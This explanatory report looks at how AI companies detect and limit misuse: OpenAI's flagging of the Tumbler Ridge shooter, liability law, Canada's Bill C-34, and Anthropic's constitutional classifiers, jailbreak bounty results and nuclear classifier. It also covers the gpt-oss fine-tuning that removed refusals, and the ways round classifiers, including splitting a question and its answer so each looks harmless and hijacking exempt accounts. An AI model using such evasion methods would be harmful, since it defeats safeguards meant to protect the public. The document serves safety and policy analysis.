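Only about one flagged person in 1,100 is planning anything. If each review takes ten minutes, reading all the flagged conversations would take more than 100 people a year. If the reviewers clear 99% of the innocent people, twelve out of every thirteen reports to the police are still wrong. For half of the reports to be right, the reviewers could report only one in every 1,200 innocent people they review.

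The company could set the detector to flag fewer people. If it then wrongly flagged only one innocent user in 100,000 but caught only half of the planners, reviewers would see about 10,000 innocent people and 500 planners, so one flagged person in 21 would be a planner. The reviewers' job would be far more manageable, but they would never see the other 500 planners.

The million innocent people in the example would include a disproportionate number of crime novelists, players of violent games, teenagers trying to shock a machine, and people frightened by their own thoughts. Reviewers can't see a user's face or ask a teacher, so they have to distinguish these people from attackers by text alone, and an attacker who calls his plan a story may write much as a novelist does. A real monitor could do better than the one in the example by following an account for months, since a growing preoccupation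 with one school is rarer than a single violent scene.

The automated detector correctly flagged Van Rootselaar, one of the few real planners among a large number of false alarms, and a human reviewer looked at her conversations. The reviewers were probably also looking at many similar conversations by people who went on to hurt nobody, so the right decision would have been harder to see then than it is in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts it reviewed that month or how many it referred, so outsiders can't tell how unusual her account looked.

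### Whether OpenAI is liable

The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI was negligent in not warning anyone and that ChatGPT's answers aided and abetted the shooting. A court could accept either claim and reject the other.

OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company as denying that it had the "special duty to warn" that psychotherapists have when a patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from a California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman the psychologist could easily have identified. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and the student killed her. The state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable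 care to protect a person in such danger.

A therapist knows a patient personally and is trained to judge how serious a threat is, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and normally reads none of their conversations. But its staff did read Van Rootselaar's conversations, which strengthens the comparison with a therapist. The comparison would be stronger still if the attacker named the school or particular people in them. No court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The court in San Francisco may not decide the question, because OpenAI argues that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

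The closest precedent for the aiding and abetting claim is a case about a book. In Maryland in 1993, a hired killer murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. He had followed a manual for contract killers published by Paladin. The victims' relatives sued Paladin, which argued that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protected it. A trial judge agreed. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court overturned his decision and allowed the case to go to a jury, but Paladin settled before the trial.

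The appeals court held that free speech doesn't protect a publisher who deliberately helps people commit murder by giving them detailed instructions. But Paladin had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped this killer. The judges also saw almost no use for the manual except murder. They suggested that a publisher who merely foresees that some reader will misuse a book would usually be protected.

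OpenAI has made no such concession. It forbids violent use and trains its models to refuse, and nearly everyone uses ChatGPT for something harmless. *Rice* therefore helps the company more than the families on the question of intent. In other ways, a chatbot is closer to an accomplice than a book is. Paladin printed the same text for every buyer and never knew who the killer was. ChatGPT answers one person's questions about that person's situation, and OpenAI had already banned this user for violent conversations. If the logs show that ChatGPT gave her specific help on the second account, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI had reason to know whom it was helping. OpenAI will presumably answer that it didn't know the second account was hers.

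*Rice* also concerns only what a publisher said, so it doesn't support the claim that OpenAI should have spoken to the police. As a Maryland case from another federal circuit, it doesn't bind a court in California.

A second set of cases concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. A widow has sued OpenAI, which replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because staff had reviewed the attacker's account. The widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, so her case may test how far *Rice* applies to a chatbot. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation.

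### Canada's bill

No Canadian law has yet followed from the shooting. The federal government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026, and it is still before a parliamentary committee. In *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to start on amendments in the new year. Even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, it may take years to come fully into effect because it leaves most details to later regulations.

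Canada's Bill C-34 would require a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says this requirement is almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

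Interrupting a novelist by mistake wastes a minute of their time, while a mistaken police report can do far more harm. But an interruption depends on the user accepting help, and ChatGPT had already suggested professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times. Talking to a person might have helped her more than another suggestion from the chatbot, if she had chosen to do so.

The bill would require companies to be open about their thresholds for reporting threats to the police (Government of Canada, 2026), but it wouldn't require them to report any threats. Had it been in force in June 2025, OpenAI could have published and applied the threshold it was using without reporting the account to anyone. British Columbia had asked for a duty to report, but The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that the federal minister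 prefers guidelines on what companies should report.

### Should companies have to report threats?

The case for a duty to report is that the company may be the only one to see the warning. The police, unlike a company, can combine a report with what they already know about a person, including guns in the home or earlier worries at school. A legal duty would also take some of the decision away from people with an interest in avoiding bad publicity. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, complained to Bond that nobody checks the companies' safety systems except those who profit from the technology.

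Most of the people harmed by a duty to report would have done nothing wrong. Users tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and The Logic points out that regulating chatbots means dealing with much more private content than regulating social media. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may stop talking about them if the conversation could lead to a police visit. A mistaken report can also leave an innocent person in police records, and a visit by armed officers is sometimes dangerous in itself. The government's review of the bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects, even without a duty to report.

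Penalties could make this worse. If a company is fined for each attacker it fails to report but not for each innocent person it reports, it will report nearly everyone its detector flags. In the invented example, the police would receive a million reports, about 900 of them justified. US law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, though it doesn't require them to look for it. That duty is easier to apply because possessing the material is a crime. A violent conversation usually isn't, so the company has to guess what the user will do next.

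A narrower duty to report could apply only when a trained reviewer concludes that a threat is credible. This would keep most innocent people out of police files and prevent executives from overruling the reviewer. If the plaintiffs' account is right, such a duty would probably have led to a report in June 2025. If OpenAI's account is right, no reviewer reached that conclusion, and the duty would have changed nothing unless the law also set a lower threshold. Companies might also be tempted to review fewer conversations, so the law would have to require a minimum level of monitoring.

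No one knows what the police would have done, either. They might have found weapons or persuaded the family to get help, or the teenager might have told them she had been writing fiction. In *Tarasoff* the police had a warning about a particular man and released him. Still, a report would have given them eight months to act.

Any such duty also gives users a reason to switch to other AI tools. The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content. OpenAI replies that the new version kept steering her towards safer answers until she wrote that she disliked it and would use other AI tools. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that is true, stricter safeguards left OpenAI with far less of her activity to monitor. Another company might have flagged her again, but it wouldn't have known about the first ban unless OpenAI had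 shared it. If she had run an open-weight model on her own computer, no company could have flagged her conversations.

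## Releasing a model that might help build weapons

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge what millions of strangers might do with it, without the kind of conversations that OpenAI's staff could read before they judged Van Rootselaar. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. It hadn't established that the model could help anyone make a weapon of mass destruction, but said it "could not rule out" that the model needed the stricter safeguards.

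### The threshold and the evidence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, defines capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, make or use such a weapon. Models well below this threshold get the baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2, which include refusal training. Level 3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and better protection of the weights against theft.

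Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasons for the decision. Opus 4 did clearly better than the company's previous best model on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. In the company's own uplift trial, Claude helped people write better plans, but the improvement was well below the level Anthropic treats as a sign of significant extra risk. But The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying the model made "critical errors" that would have kept many people from succeeding. It also couldn't reliably complete tasks in computational biology. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had improved less and kept the baseline protections.

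The evidence was mixed, but the policy allows the higher level to apply without proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic explains that the level applies both to a model that has crossed the threshold and to one that the company hasn't yet shown to be far enough below it. Without the second condition, a company could release a model first and finish the tests later. The tests also take longer as models approach the threshold, so a company would be most tempted to do this when the risk was greatest.

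Safeguards can be worth adding even when it is uncertain whether a model needs them. Suppose they cost $10 million, and leaving them off a model that needs them would do $10 billion of harm on average. If the safeguards prevented all of that harm, they would be worth their cost whenever the chance that the model needs them was above one in 1,000. If they prevented only half, the chance would have to be above one in 500. Nobody knows the real figures, but the harm from a biological weapon could be so large that even a small probability matters.

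The same reasoning could also justify not releasing the model at all, since safeguards sometimes fail. Whether it was right to release Opus 4 with safeguards therefore depends on how good they are. Anthropic also applied the safeguards early because it expected later models to cross the threshold and wanted to find any faults before then. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

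Level 3 also includes protections against theft of the weights. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at capable thieves who don't work for a government. For instance, two people have to approve access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If the weights took up a terabyte and a thief could send out only a megabyte a second without being noticed, copying them would take almost 12 days.

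### Classifiers trained from written rules

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers that screen what users write and what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains them. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes thousands of questions and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rewords them and disguises some with known jailbreaks. The researchers then fine-tune the classifiers on the results.

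The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. Written rules are also quick to change. If a new danger appears, staff can add a rule and generate new examples without collecting real conversations about it.

One classifier reads the user's request. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate rises above a set level, the software cuts the answer off.

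The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a field. A beginner trying to build a weapon needs many correct answers, so getting one by luck is of little use to him. An expert who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online for beginners to copy. Anthropic therefore pays testers who report such methods, has contractors look for them on public forums and black markets, and aims to retrain its classifiers within days or weeks.

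### Catch rates, wrongful refusals and cost

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. That version refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built another and tested it with automated attacks. The model refused 14% of these attacks by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. They also raised the cost of running it by 23.7%.

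These results come from two systems, and people tested only the one that refused too much. The practical one faced only automated attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by people on a practical system. It also reports that attackers could get past the 2025 design by making the question and the answer each look harmless when read separately, so its "exchange classifier" reads them together.

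It was more expensive, so they added a cheaper check in front of it. As a model writes, it computes many internal numbers for each token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. It needs almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the numbers. In an example the researchers give, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, and a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. The probe checks everything and passes on the suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to the exchange classifier. For those, the software combines the two scores:

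final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. The table compares four systems, and the first is a newer implementation of the 2025 design. A serious weakness here means an attack that got the system to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
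|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the fall in cost. The last system adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, whereas the first added roughly a quarter, if it matched the 2025 version. A company can hardly argue now that it can't afford such a safeguard.

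The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the last system. If it were only as secure as the first, they would have found 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would have been about 12%. The last system is probably more secure, but one discovery is too little evidence to show by how much. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

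Some attacks that get past a classifier also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without an attack, 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who has to use such a method therefore gets much less reliable help. But the difference between the two suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

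### The nuclear classifier

For nuclear weapons, a company can't easily write the rules itself, because governments keep the most important facts secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They worded the list to avoid revealing secrets. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

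The company couldn't show the agency its users' conversations, so both sides tested the classifier on hundreds of invented ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time. From these figures, about 73% of the test conversations must have been harmful. Hardly any real conversations are harmful, so the rate of false alarms matters far more in real use than it did in the test. If there were 300 test conversations, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of them.

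The classifier raised false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. At the time of the announcement, the classifier monitored only part of Claude's traffic.

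### Guns, knives and ordinary explosives

None of these classifiers is meant to block help with the weapons most attackers use. Anthropic's new classifiers for Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, and the company was considering adding other CBRN threats. Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs on CBRN questions. Anthropic states that its Level 3 measures against misuse don't address non-CBRN harms. The measures also aren't meant to stop a user from getting a single commonly available fact, even about a chemical weapon.

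Only refusal training and the company's general monitoring therefore cover guns, knives and ordinary explosives. Boko Haram, Livelsberger and Van Rootselaar all used guns or explosives. The CBRN classifiers also don't cover either of GAO's scenarios, a homemade bomb and an attack on the power grid, so Claude could give the investigators a workable plan without any of those classifiers failing.

The limit follows from the policy's purpose, which is to prevent catastrophes. A pandemic could kill millions of people, far more than a shooting could. The limit also reduces wrongful refusals. Most questions about knives come from cooks, and most questions about guns come from hunters, sport shooters and writers, so a strict classifier for either would annoy many people while stopping very few attacks.

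Explosives are a better candidate for a classifier, for the same reasons that they suit a data filter better. The training method would work for them, since staff would mainly have to write new rules. Screening every conversation with a probe takes almost no extra computation. Such a classifier might have stopped some of the answers that Boko Haram's bomb-makers got.

### OpenAI releases the weights of gpt-oss

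Classifiers work only while the developer runs the model. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it had to assume that someone would remove every safeguard. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to measure how dangerous the model would then be. They acted as an attacker who had expert knowledge of machine learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

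They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero and it lost none of its general ability, so the refusal training offered no protection against this attacker. Next they trained the model to be as good as possible at biology, using specialist questions, laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to correct, and a web browser. They did something similar for computer attacks.

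The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with the closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold for biology. A model reaches that threshold if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse on the other biology tests that OpenAI ran itself. On four tests from SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High in biology or computer security.

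OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did without the hostile training. The altered version generally did better than the other models, but the researchers hadn't given those models the same training, so the difference looks larger than it is. They concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology.

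Testing the altered model is a much better basis for a release decision than counting how often the original refuses. But the tests covered only the training methods OpenAI had in the summer of 2025, and attackers can keep the weights for years and apply later ones. The tests also involved only written questions and computer exercises, not laboratory work.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training text and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. To see whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology text OpenAI hadn't halved. After similar training to stop them refusing requests, the two models did about equally well in biology. Halving a collection is a weak measure, because a fact that appears in ten documents will probably still appear in about five. The researchers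 add that the result might also mean an attacker who gave gpt-oss more biology text wouldn't gain much quickly.

OpenAI's decision looks very different from Anthropic's three months earlier, but the companies used similar thresholds. Both depend on whether a model gives beginners real help with a weapon. Anthropic couldn't rule this out for Opus 4, so it added safeguards. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss was below the threshold and gave up the possibility of adding safeguards later. The models may really have differed that much, or the companies may have interpreted uncertain evidence differently, and nobody outside them had the authority to decide which explanation was right.

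### How far behind open models are

The safeguards on a closed model protect less once an open-weight model can do the same things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability to measure how far open models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026. For each open model, he found the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

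The gap isn't shrinking steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months in September, using different measures.

A safeguard on the best closed model gives the world about three to six months before people can run an equally capable model without that safeguard. This is a rough guide, because the index doesn't test knowledge of weapons and a developer can make an open model worse in one field than its general score suggests, as Moonshot did when it filtered data on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro. DNA suppliers could use those months to improve their screening, and software companies could repair flaws that the new model finds. Open models are now well beyond Opus 4 in general capability, so the classifiers that Anthropic built for it matter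 mainly because they also safeguard its successors.

### Who gets the unrestricted version

The classifiers most hinder people who have good reasons to ask about dangerous biology. The production system flagged only 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, but the flags aren't spread evenly among users. If one request in 500 concerned biology close to the forbidden subjects, and all the flags fell on those requests, the system would block a quarter of them. A vaccine researcher could then find the model nearly useless, even if the average user never noticed a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe, used by itself, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than other classifiers did.

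Vetted access is meant to solve this. Under the rules Anthropic published with Opus 4, an organisation that already has a relationship with the company can apply for an exemption. Anthropic checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage rules. An approved organisation is exempt only from certain classifiers. Anthropic continues to monitor its use and can turn the classifiers back on.

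These conditions suit large laboratories much better than doctoral students, small foreign institutes or independent researchers, whose work may be equally legitimate but who have no history with the company. The same problem arises in computer security, where many of the people who find flaws work alone. A company could check individuals instead, but it would need a way to confirm their identity and purpose. GAO's investigators opened ordinary accounts under invented names, which shows that standard registration does little to verify users.

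Credentials don't prove good intentions either. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked them. Some of this research may have had a peaceful purpose. But checking that these users were real scientists would not have been enough to identify them as a risk, so monitoring users after approval matters at least as much as the approval itself. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company acted voluntarily and that no law would have stopped the users.

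Vetted access also creates accounts worth stealing. An attacker who takes over an exempt account gets past the classifiers without a jailbreak. Narrow exemptions limit the damage. A laboratory exempt for virology doesn't need help with nuclear physics, so the classifiers can still block those requests from its account. GRAM's modules could apply the same limit inside the model.

### Holding a model back

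In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic had added safeguards to Opus 4 because it was uncertain about the model, but this time it delayed release because it doubted the safeguards themselves.

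The same essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and better protect the weights. Some headlines confused this delay with the pause in releases. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The training delay affects what the next model will be like, while the release pause keeps outsiders from misusing existing models, which the company's own staff can still use within limits.

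A voluntary pause costs the company sales and does not restrict its competitors' models, which a determined attacker can use instead. Amodei argues that a leading company can raise standards by example, because rivals copy practices that attract staff and customers. This may work for a cheap classifier that every company can adopt. It seems less likely to work for a long pause, because rivals gain more the longer it lasts. Amodei also wants legislation, including compulsory risk assessments and independent testing.

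On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. A forced withdrawal can work only for a closed model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. An executive order from the same month had created only a voluntary arrangement, under which companies give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

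State laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation.

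These laws make a company's framework public but largely let the company choose its own thresholds. Outsiders can see that a company promised strong safeguards for a model that might help beginners make weapons, but they have to trust the company's word on whether a particular model might do so. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so.
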